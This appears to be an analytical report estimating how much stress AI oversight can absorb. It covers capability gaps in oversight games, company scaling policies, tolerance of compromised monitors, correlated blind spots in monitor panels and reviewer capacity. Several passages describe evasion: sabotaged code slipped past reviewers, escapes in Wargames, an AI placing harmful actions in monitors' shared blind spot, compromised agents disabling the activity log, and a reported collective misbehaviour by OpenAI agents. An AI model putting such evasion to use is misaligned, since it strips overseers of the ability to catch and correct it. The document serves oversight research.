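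In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another reviews it. Here, by contrast, general ability helped the hiding model more than the reviewer. Stronger models did better in the hiding role mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Working programs from stronger models were no more likely to fool the reviewer than those from weaker models.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that people could oversee a much stronger model by working up to it in steps. At each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they calculated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0%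 in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

These percentages are the calculated chance that a whole chain of oversight holds. Engels and colleagues played only single-step games and assumed that the steps are independent and that no rating levels off. Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking sides at random. In the other games, random players almost never win. The low figure for Wargames is probably due more to weak monitors than to skilful escapes, since general ability hardly helped the escaping side.

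The players were models from 2024 and early 2025, and they attacked oversight because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained to be adversarial, but many of the models were proprietary and they could not retrain them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that better models make better monitors. Nine language models acting as safety monitors fell 30 to 49 points short of the achievable score, with no detectable link between shortfall and capability, although nine models are too few to reveal a modest link.

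### A worked margin

A simplified version of the Elo model turns a required success rate into a margin. Let g be the gap in general ability between the overseen AI and its overseer. Let b be the overseer's built-in advantage, which might come from access to the AI's logs or the power to restrict its tools. If game ratings rise point for point with general ability, then

success = 1/(1 + 10^((g − b)/400)).

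The largest gap that still gives a success rate p is

g = b − 400·log₁₀(p/(1 − p)).

With b = 600 and p = 90%, the margin is about 218 points. The table shows the margin for other illustrative values.

| Success required | b = 400 | b = 600 | b = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| 80% | 159 | 359 | 559 |
| 90% | 18 | 218 | 418 |
| 99% | −398 | −198 | 2 |

A negative margin means the overseer must be more capable than the AI. With b = 600, an overseer exactly as capable as the AI succeeds 97% of the time, so it would need a lead of about 198 points to meet a 99% standard.

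Any error in b changes the margin by the same number of points, and b is hard to measure. Suppose an overseer wins 97 of 100 test games against an equally capable opponent. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. That puts b between roughly 410 and 880, and the margin for 90% success between about 30 and 500 points. An organisation that wants a high-confidence margin would have to report the lower figure of about 30 points.

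The margin also depends on the slopes. If each point of general ability adds only half a point to the AI's skill at evasion, the margin rises from 218 to 437 points, and if it adds two points, the margin falls to 109. The advantage b can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Suppose evasion improves point for point with general ability but oversight improves only half as fast, a milder version of the pattern in Backdoor Code. After both sides gain 200 points of general ability, b drops from 600 to 500 and the margin from 218 to 118.

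Splitting oversight into steps helps only when the gap is large. With b = 600 and a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 76% of the time, and two steps of 200 points each succeed 83% of the time. But if the whole chain has to succeed 90% of the time, two steps cover a total gap of only 187 points, less than the 218 that one step covers.

A 90% standard also offers less protection than it seems to if each new model brings an independent risk of failure. Engels and colleagues consider the case in which one failure means permanent loss of control. With a 10% chance of failure per generation, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 6.6 generations, or about 20 months if a new generation arrives every three months.

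### Margins in company policy

According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy's early testing method involved a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and the capability level that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic was to repeat its tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. A model that only just had the sixfold buffer could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level.

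Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted about a year. When the company reviewed the policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In the new version, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests, and asked only for informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. It used calendar time to account for improvements made after the main training run because it could not measure their effect.

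Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets no compute interval or buffer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does not put a number on "significantly". At each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Dropping a buffer that nobody could measure is more honest than keeping it, but outsiders can no longer check whether a model has stayed within the limit.

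A fixed calendar interval also allows bigger jumps when progress speeds up. Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress is effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold. Over six months between reports, that would mean a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one, and a ninefold increase is more than the old buffer. Anthropic's extra analyses are meant to catch such cases, but they depend on someone noticing the jump.

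OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in late November 2026, when Pachocki wrote that developers should agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki predicted further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are better at recognising when they are being tested. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

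The proposal has the right form because, in the Elo example, it would cap the gap g and raise the cap only as the overseers' advantage b grows. But it gives no number for the cap or for b. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, concludes that it amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, because the first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a lab could fail such a test, although nobody can hold a lab to it yet.

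Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' own models, especially if a cap pushed them to put all their effort into later stages of training.

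The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is still hard to say how capable models must be before the chance that they undermine control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Abilities may also combine in ways that researchers do not yet understand, so people could agree on a threshold and still not know when a model had crossed it.

### Jumps seen in 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup. If we read these scores as win rates against the test, the rise equals more than 940 Elo points, over four times the 218-point margin in the example. The comparison is very rough because the points measure skill at one kind of puzzle, while the margin refers to general ability. The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted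 to OpenAI's models, which would convert to an infinite rise in Elo.

Steady progress in capability can produce a sudden jump in the score on one test. On an Elo curve, a model that gains 800 points can go from a 9% to a 91% success rate on tasks of a given difficulty, with most of the change in the middle of that range. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's simulated network while its successor did so in every completed run. Oversight can fail just as abruptly. With b = 600, its success rate falls from 90% to 50% as the gap widens from 218 to 600 points.

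General ability also seems to have jumped, judging by perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from Pachocki's essay: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4's score in late 2025, so OpenAI's models have improved by roughly 0.15 in about a year, nearly twice the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The window Pachocki singles out is another 0.06 to 0.08 away, so a second year of progress at the 2026 rate would take OpenAI's models through it.

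The size of this jump may be mismeasured. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. It also reports that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Even an exact score would not show which abilities come with it. In the same post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

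### Why speed matters as well as size

Overseers adapt over time, so an advance that would be harmless if it came slowly can be disastrous if it comes fast. Scientists call this kind of failure rate-induced tipping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down so that risk prevention has time to keep up with capability.

A small model shows how speed and size interact. Suppose AI gains v points of general ability a month, and overseers close the gap g with better tools and training:

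dg/dt = v − 0.2·g(1 − g/600).

As the gap between AI capability and oversight widens, overseers catch up faster because they find more to fix, gaining at most 30 points a month when the gap is 300 points. Beyond that they slow down, because they understand less of what they are overseeing. Beyond 600 points they lose ground even if AI stops improving, perhaps because they depend on systems they cannot check.

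The numbers in this example are invented. If AI improves by 20 points a month, the gap settles at 127 points, and oversight can survive a further sudden jump of up to 346 points. At 28 points a month, the gap settles at 223 points, and oversight can survive a jump of only 155. Above 30 points a month, the gap never settles, and oversight fails even without a sudden jump. Oversight can therefore survive an advance of 1,200 points spread evenly over five years, but not the same advance in one year. A margin measured in a year of slow progress could greatly overstate the jump that oversight can survive in a year of fast progress.

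Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. The company would treat AI research as automated if it saw or expected progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because AI was doing the research, and if the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to turn into a workable test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary limit and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead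 of 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

In the model above, even a short wait helps if progress is close to the limit. If each generation takes 91 days and immediately starts helping to build the next, adding a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 15% and slows progress from 28 points a month to about 24. The largest survivable jump then rises from 155 points to about 262. A 90-day wait would nearly halve the original pace and raise the largest survivable jump to about 437 points. These gains vanish if the company makes each generation a big enough step to make up for the wait.

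AI progress can still be fast when there is a delay before new capability feeds back into research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI that speeds up AI research until its capability becomes infinite in a finite time. A fixed delay prevents this, but capability still grows faster than exponentially, because its logarithm grows exponentially. The paper also models a race in which a constant share of research goes to oversight. It suggests measuring how quickly oversight problems get harder, how much extra researchers contribute, and how much money goes into oversight.

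## How many agents or monitors can be compromised

Oversight can fail without a jump in AI capability if enough monitors stop doing their job faithfully. The earlier example with two shocks assumed that oversight fails once 20% of monitors are compromised. Computer scientists have proved an exact limit for a related problem, in which a group must agree on a decision even though some members lie. In experiments, groups of AI agents have done both better and worse than this limit.

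### The one-third bound

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, called lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order. Traitors may say anything, including different things to different generals.

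Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

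The argument extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f of them, which would solve a problem that has no solution. To withstand f traitors, a group of n therefore needs

n ≥ 3f + 1,

or four members for one traitor and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues also give a method that works at this limit. In a group of four, each lieutenant passes on the order it received and then follows the majority of the three versions it has heard. Larger groups repeat the exchange in layers, so a single order among seven generals takes 156 messages.

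The method works only if every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone notices when one is missing. Seven monitors that communicate through a shared log might not withstand even one compromised member if that member can edit the log. Unforgeable signatures stop compromised members from misreporting what others said, so the honest members can agree on an instruction however many are compromised. A majority vote still requires the honest members to outnumber the compromised ones, and Pease, Shostak and Lamport found in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that, with signatures, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f compromised ones. Before that work, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them even without signatures.

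Oversight can avoid the Byzantine generals problem if a trusted program collects every verdict, because monitors then can't send conflicting verdicts to each other. The table shows how many monitors can be compromised before the group fails to stop a harmful action, assuming every uncompromised monitor recognises the harm.

| Rule | 4 monitors | 7 monitors | 10 monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exchange unsigned messages and follow the majority | 1 | 2 | 3 |
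| A trusted program counts the votes and follows the majority | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Any one monitor can stop the AI system | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Letting any monitor stop the system gives the largest margin, but a single compromised monitor can then halt all work, and managers might respond by ignoring it.

The assumption that honest monitors recognise the harm matters a great deal, because if five honest monitors split three to two, two compromised ones can reverse the result. Lamport and colleagues accept this because, when loyal generals are almost evenly divided, neither plan can be called bad. But honest monitors could be evenly divided over a program change that is in fact sabotage.

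### Experiments on teams of AI agents

One experiment seems to exceed the one-third bound. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, had seven language-model agents discuss ten school mathematics problems and labelled six of them malicious. Across seven arrangements of who could talk to whom, the group still answered 70% to 90% of the problems correctly, whereas groups of simple programs with fixed answers failed with more than two or three malicious members.

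The six supposedly malicious agents were just weaker. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, while the seventh ran GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers chose problems that tend to separate strong models from weak ones. Before any discussion, the seven agents' average accuracy was between 63% and 71%, so the six must have been right more than half the time. If they had always been wrong, the average could not have exceeded 14%.

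Even with six real liars, the result would not contradict the theorem, because the generals know the order only from one another's messages, while an agent with a school mathematics problem can work out the answer itself and ignore the other agents. Overseers can seldom check an answer this way. Zheng and colleagues also used ten questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. On these questions, the group's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

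Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to confident agents. In one version, a program estimated each agent's confidence from its internal activity, and the group got every problem right even though all six weak agents started out wrong. In another, the agents stated their own confidence, which an adversary can fake. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) added agents that gave poor answers and always claimed to be fully confident. On math competition problems, one such agent among seven cut the group's accuracy to zero. On another set of problems, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right on their own, but only 10% right after discussing them with three adversaries.

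Lee and colleagues prevented most of this damage by having each agent score the others' answers. In each round, an agent discards up to three answers that score lower than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. After six rounds, the four strong agents were still right 93% of the time. Three of the seven agents were adversaries, one more than the theorem allows, but here, too, the agents could check the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on agents scoring answers reliably, and they tested only one kind of attack.

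Agents can also fail at random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, gave every agent a probability p of producing a random answer in each round and measured resilience as

R = (1/F(0)) · ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

where F(p) is the group's accuracy at failure rate p. Larger groups with more links generally scored higher, but the design mattered too. On hard mathematics problems, groups of ten agents limited to ten links scored anywhere from 0.49 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers connected and instructed them. This measure is an average, so it can hide a threshold. A group whose accuracy falls steadily to zero as p rises scores 0.5. So does one that keeps its full accuracy until p reaches 0.5 and then fails completely.

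A faulty agent's position can matter more than its share of the team. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six small teams, each with one faulty agent. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work along a line, 10.5% in teams of equals, and 5.5% in teams where a higher-level agent compared several versions of the answer. The linear teams lost the most even though the faulty agent was at most a third of the team, while in one team of equals it was half. Performance fell most in code generation, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. Adding an agent that inspected messages and instructing agents to challenge each other recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in the more vulnerable teams. However, the faulty agent was always an ordinary member, never the one that gave the final answer, so the small loss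 in the hierarchical teams is no evidence that they would perform well if the higher-level agent were compromised.

### Agreement when nobody can check the answer

AI agents can fail to agree even when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. Agreement was unreliable, especially in larger groups, and a few deliberately disruptive agents made it even less reliable. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. A panel of monitors that failed in this way would not approve anything harmful, but it might also fail to stop something harmful in time.

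*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when they have well over the 3f + 1 members that theory requires to tolerate f compromised agents. Meeting this bound guarantees only that some method of reaching agreement will work, and agents left to talk freely may not follow it. Adding a conventional algorithm that discards extreme values before agents update their own restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from every other.

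The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention also depends on the model. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents settled on a shared name for something, and then a committed minority kept using a different one. Everyone switched if the minority exceeded a critical share of the population, while a smaller minority left the population in a mixed state. The critical share ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, and it also depended on which name the group had started with. A tolerance measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

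It may be possible to estimate such a tipping point from small tests. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that tipping becomes more predictable as populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents, and that the critical share approaches a value researchers can calculate. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses measurements on single agents to calculate how many messages from other agents each agent must read before a false consensus becomes unstable. A blind prediction for one model failed because a threshold measured on one set of claims did not hold for another. The calculation matched the outcomes once the threshold was measured for each claim.

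### How connections set the tolerance

Networks can lose their ability to recover quite suddenly as more of their members go wrong. Rungta, Meena and Sinha (2018), in *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness*, simulated networks in which each element follows

dx/dt = x − x³ + C(m − x),

where m is the average state of its neighbours and C is the strength of their influence. On its own, an element settles at +1 or −1, which could stand for a faithful and a compromised monitor. Rungta and colleagues started with every element in the same state, knocked some of them into the other, and measured basin stability, the probability that the whole network returned.

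In a ring of 100 elements with C = 1, basin stability stayed close to 1 until about four neighbouring elements were disturbed, then dropped sharply. With eight disturbed, the ring never recovered at any strength tested. The ring was more stable when the disturbed elements were scattered. The critical share was inversely proportional to the size of the ring, so a ring of 1,000 would also fail at about four elements, or 0.4%.

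By contrast, a star network, in which every outer element connects only to a central hub, usually recovered with 70% of its outer elements disturbed, and in one run with 90 of the 99. But disturbing the hub alone could bring down the whole network. This is because the hub responds to the average of all the outer elements, while each of them responds only to the hub. The trusted program that counts monitors' votes is a hub of this kind, so a panel that tolerates three compromised monitors out of seven may not tolerate any tampering with the count.

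The decline is not always so abrupt. Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, disturbed randomly chosen elements in a simulated network of 81 oscillators. The probability of return fell roughly as

1.018 · exp(−0.037m),

where m is the number disturbed. They give a critical number of 60, but this is where the probability of return drops below 10%. For a return probability of at least 90%, the same formula allows only three. In their model of the British power grid, which has 120 nodes, the critical number is 70, but there the probability of return has fallen to 0.1%. Mitra and colleagues add that a targeted attack might need far fewer elements than a random one.

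Nobody has shown that monitors follow equations like these, but the simulations show that a tolerance such as "30% of monitors" is incomplete unless it also specifies which monitors, how they are connected and what chance of recovery is acceptable.

### Monitors that fail together

Suppose five monitors vote on each piece of AI work, the majority decides, and each monitor misses 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that at least three miss the same fault is

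10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086,

or 0.86%. But if the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss the same faults, and the majority fails 10% of the time. The extra four monitors add nothing.

Even a small shared blind spot can make a majority vote fail much more often. Suppose all five monitors miss the same 1% of faults, their other misses are independent, and each still misses 10% of faults overall. The majority then fails 1.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as if all misses were independent. With a shared blind spot of 5%, it fails 5.1% of the time, and adding more monitors with that blind spot cannot bring the rate below 5%.

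These rates assume that faults arise by chance. An AI system that had found the blind spot could put every harmful action there. The panel would then miss them all even with no monitors compromised, so its margin against that system, counted in compromised monitors, would be zero.

Deliberate compromise can also affect several monitors at once. If all five run the same model, a message that deceives one may deceive them all. The monitored agents can misbehave together too, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

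### Estimating the effective number of monitors

An organisation can measure how much its monitors' mistakes overlap by giving them all the same cases with known answers. It records a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct verdict, calculates the correlation between every pair of monitors, and takes the average, ρ. The effective number of independent monitors is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

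Five monitors count as five if their average correlation ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. Adding more monitors cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ if ρ stays the same.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

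Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistakes so often that together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Mixing model families helps, but much of the overlap remains. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

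| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges made from five small downloadable models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judges of product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The tasks differ, so these figures don't rank the panels, and none of the judges was looking for sabotage. To measure its own monitors, an organisation would have to plant faults in AI work and see which ones each monitor misses. Good monitors are the hardest to measure, because a thousand planted faults would produce only about ten misses from a monitor that misses 1%. The test also won't reveal any blind spots the monitors share with the people who plant the faults.

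Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right, so it should not be put into the majority-vote formula as if it were a real count. Suppose three of the five monitors are copies of one model and the other two are independent. The average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3, but the panel fails 10% of the time because the three copies form a majority on their own. In the example with a shared blind spot of 5%, the correlation is higher (0.47) and the effective number is lower (1.7), but the panel fails about half as often. An organisation should therefore also count directly how often a majority of its monitors miss the same planted fault.

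More independence doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, but a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time.

### When a share is the wrong unit

For deliberate attacks, counting the models that monitors run on makes more sense than counting the monitors themselves. Seven monitors that exchange unsigned messages can tolerate two compromised members. If they run on three different models, at least three monitors must share a model, and compromising that model exceeds the limit. If they run on four models, with no more than two monitors on each, the panel can survive the compromise of any one model. The same check applies to anything else monitors share, such as instructions, data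 sources or an administrator's account.

Claims about what fraction of compromised agents a system can tolerate are also incomplete without rules for who counts as a member, as *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in systems of several AI agents, points out. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are compromised, which is within the one-third bound. If those 30 can start new agents that also get a vote, five more compromised agents are enough to break the bound, because 35 of 105 is one third and the share must stay below that.

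Sometimes only the number of compromised agents matters, not their share of the total. If any agent in a company can switch off the activity log that every monitor relies on, one compromised agent is enough to disable all the monitors, whether it is 2% of a team of 50 or 0.2% of a team of 500. Adding agents then weakens oversight. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5% in a team of 50 to 39% in a team of 500. Requiring two agents to approve any change to the log lowers these figures to about 0.1% and 9%, provided that one agent being compromised doesn't make it more likely that others are.

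## How much staff, compute and time oversight can lose

Oversight can fail even if every monitor is honest, because it has too few people, too little computing power or too little time. These shocks are easier to measure than a jump in AI capability, since companies already count staff, processor hours and minutes.

### Capacity and load

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is about companies that use AI to do AI research, but its terms fit other AI work too. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight people achieve. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, which depends on expertise as well as on staff and monitoring tools. A company may leave some of its capacity unused, through neglect or to save money.

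Suppose monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a day, and a company has 20 reviewers who can each handle 60. Together they can handle 1,200, which is enough. If managers move five reviewers to product work, the other 15 can handle only 900, leaving a gap of 100 unreviewed alerts a day even though the company still employs enough people to close it.

If three reviewers fall ill, the team can still handle 1,020 alerts a day, which is enough. If four fall ill, it can handle only 960, and a backlog grows by 40 alerts a day. After ten days the backlog is 400 alerts. Once the four return, the team has spare capacity for 200 alerts a day and clears the backlog in two days.

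A deadline makes the margin smaller. Suppose alerts arrive at random over an eight-hour working day and take eight minutes each to review on average. In a standard queueing model, almost no alert waits longer than 30 minutes when all 20 reviewers are at work. With two absent, about 0.5% of alerts wait that long, and with three absent, the share eventually rises to about 26%. A company that must start reviewing nearly every alert within 30 minutes can therefore lose only two reviewers, although its backlog would not start to grow until it lost four.

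The load in this example is much heavier than the one OpenAI's reviewers faced early in 2026. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or fewer than seven a day, from tens of millions of coding sessions. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. But a faulty update to a monitor could raise the load overnight. One extra false alarm per thousand sessions would have added tens of thousands of alerts over the same period.

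Automation changes both how much oversight a company can do and how much it needs. Chan and colleagues note that automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and that companies can watch AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people. But agents produce more code and more decisions to review, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Researchers may also spend the freed time making AI more capable.

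A growing workload can use up the margin even if no reviewers leave. If alerts increase by 5% a month, the number of reviewers the team can lose falls from three to two after one month, to one after two months and to none after three. In the fourth month, the full team is overloaded.

Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would help a company notice such a trend. The table lists the five they recommend for tracking oversight and what each might add to an estimate of the margin.

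| Metric | Possible use in estimating the margin | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Where a missed error would matter most | Lower |
| How researchers spend their time | How many hours oversight really gets | Lower |
| Lists of AI systems' permissions | How much harm an unreviewed action could do | Lower |
| Incidents of AI subverting oversight | Whether alerts reflect evasion as well as error | Medium |
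| Retrospective checks on oversight | How many errors reviewers miss | Highest |

The last metric is probably the most useful for estimating a margin, because the others do not show whether reviewers reach the right verdict. Chan and colleagues advise reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increased.

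People disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, but tracking changes in the demand for it, without setting an absolute level, is enough to show whether the gap between demand and capacity is widening. Calculating how much staff, compute or time oversight can lose does require an absolute level, so a company has to add its own standard, such as reviewing every alert within a day.

### From overload to threshold

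So far this is only a temporary overload, because the backlog always clears once the reviewers return. As in the earlier backlog example, there is a threshold only if waiting work creates more work. Let B be the backlog, and suppose each alert in it leads to φ further alerts a day. With all 20 reviewers back at work,

dB/dt = 1,000 + φB − 1,200.

The backlog B shrinks only if it is below 200/φ. If every 20 waiting alerts produce one more each day, φ is 0.05 and the threshold is 4,000 alerts. The next table shows how long a team that starts with no backlog can be short of staff before its backlog crosses this threshold.

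| Reviewers absent | Initial growth in backlog per day | Days until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | Never |
| 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 6 | 160 | 16 |
| 10 | 400 | 8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.6 |

Total working days lost would be a poor measure of this margin, because the total the team can lose depends on how many people are missing. It can lose four people for 36 days, a total of about 143 working days, but it can lose all 20 for only 3.6 days, a total of about 73.

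The feedback has little effect during a short absence. If four reviewers are away for ten days, the backlog reaches 519 instead of 400 and takes almost three days to clear instead of two. If they are away for 35 days, just short of the threshold, the backlog reaches about 3,800 and takes two months to clear.

A company could estimate φ without letting its backlog get near the threshold, by taking a sample of unreviewed alerts and tracing how many later alerts come from them. The estimate matters because the threshold is 10,000 alerts if φ is 0.02 but only 2,000 if it is 0.1. But φ might rise as the backlog grows, so a value measured on small backlogs could overstate the margin.

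Reviewing the most dangerous alerts first could keep most staff absences from causing a runaway backlog. Suppose 250 of each day's 1,000 alerts cause all the further ones if left unreviewed, and reviewers can recognise them. With 15 of the 20 reviewers absent, the remaining five can still handle 300 alerts a day, enough to cover all 250. Most of the other alerts would wait until the full team could clear them. This depends on recognising the dangerous alerts, which would be hardest if an AI system were trying to make its actions look routine.

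### When the wrong people leave

A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would stall it. Researchers estimate it by working out from the project's history who knows each file, then removing the people who know the most files, one at a time, until more than half the files have nobody left who knows them.

A software project's truck factor, the number of developers whose loss would stall it, is often very small. A 2016 analysis of 133 popular open-source projects found that about two-thirds had a truck factor of one or two. But a later study of about 1,900 projects found that 16% had lost all their key developers at some point, and that 41% of those survived because others took over. A low truck factor is therefore a reason to worry, but a project can survive losing all its key developers.

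In the reviewer example, suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily alerts concern a training system that only two reviewers understand. If both leave, the team can still review 1,080 alerts a day, more than it receives, but nobody can competently judge those 50. The truck factor for that work is two, although the team as a whole could lose three people and still have enough capacity for the daily total.

If three people were absent at random, both specialists would be among them only 1.6% of the time. But specialists who work together may leave together, for instance to join the same competitor or after a dispute over safety. A company can easily test for this by asking both specialists to stand aside for a day, while remaining on call, and then checking their colleagues' verdicts.

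### Reviewers who get bad advice

Reviewers who stay may also become less reliable, particularly if they depend on an AI assistant to sort and explain alerts. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for people whose AI advice gets worse. It compares their performance q(t) with their performance q₀ before the change:

p(t) = q(t)/q₀.

The share of performance that survives is 1 minus the average amount by which p falls below 1 over a stated period. Liu calculated this and related measures from five public studies with 1,074 participants.

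In a chess study, the quality of the AI advice dropped partway through. Participants' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, although only ten trials followed the change. Misleading advice also reduced performance in judging art and in dermatology. In another study, a tutorial made people better at assessing their own reasoning but did not improve their performance under the challenge. Training reviewers to know their limits may therefore not be enough to protect their verdicts.

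If a test used only wrong advice, reviewers could score well by ignoring the assistant. In the art study, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Liu therefore recommends measuring how people perform with each kind of advice.

These were individuals doing short tasks, and none of them was overseeing an AI system. But the calculation carries over to a review team. If n reviewers remain and each works at a share p of the normal rate, the team keeps up when

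60np > 1,000.

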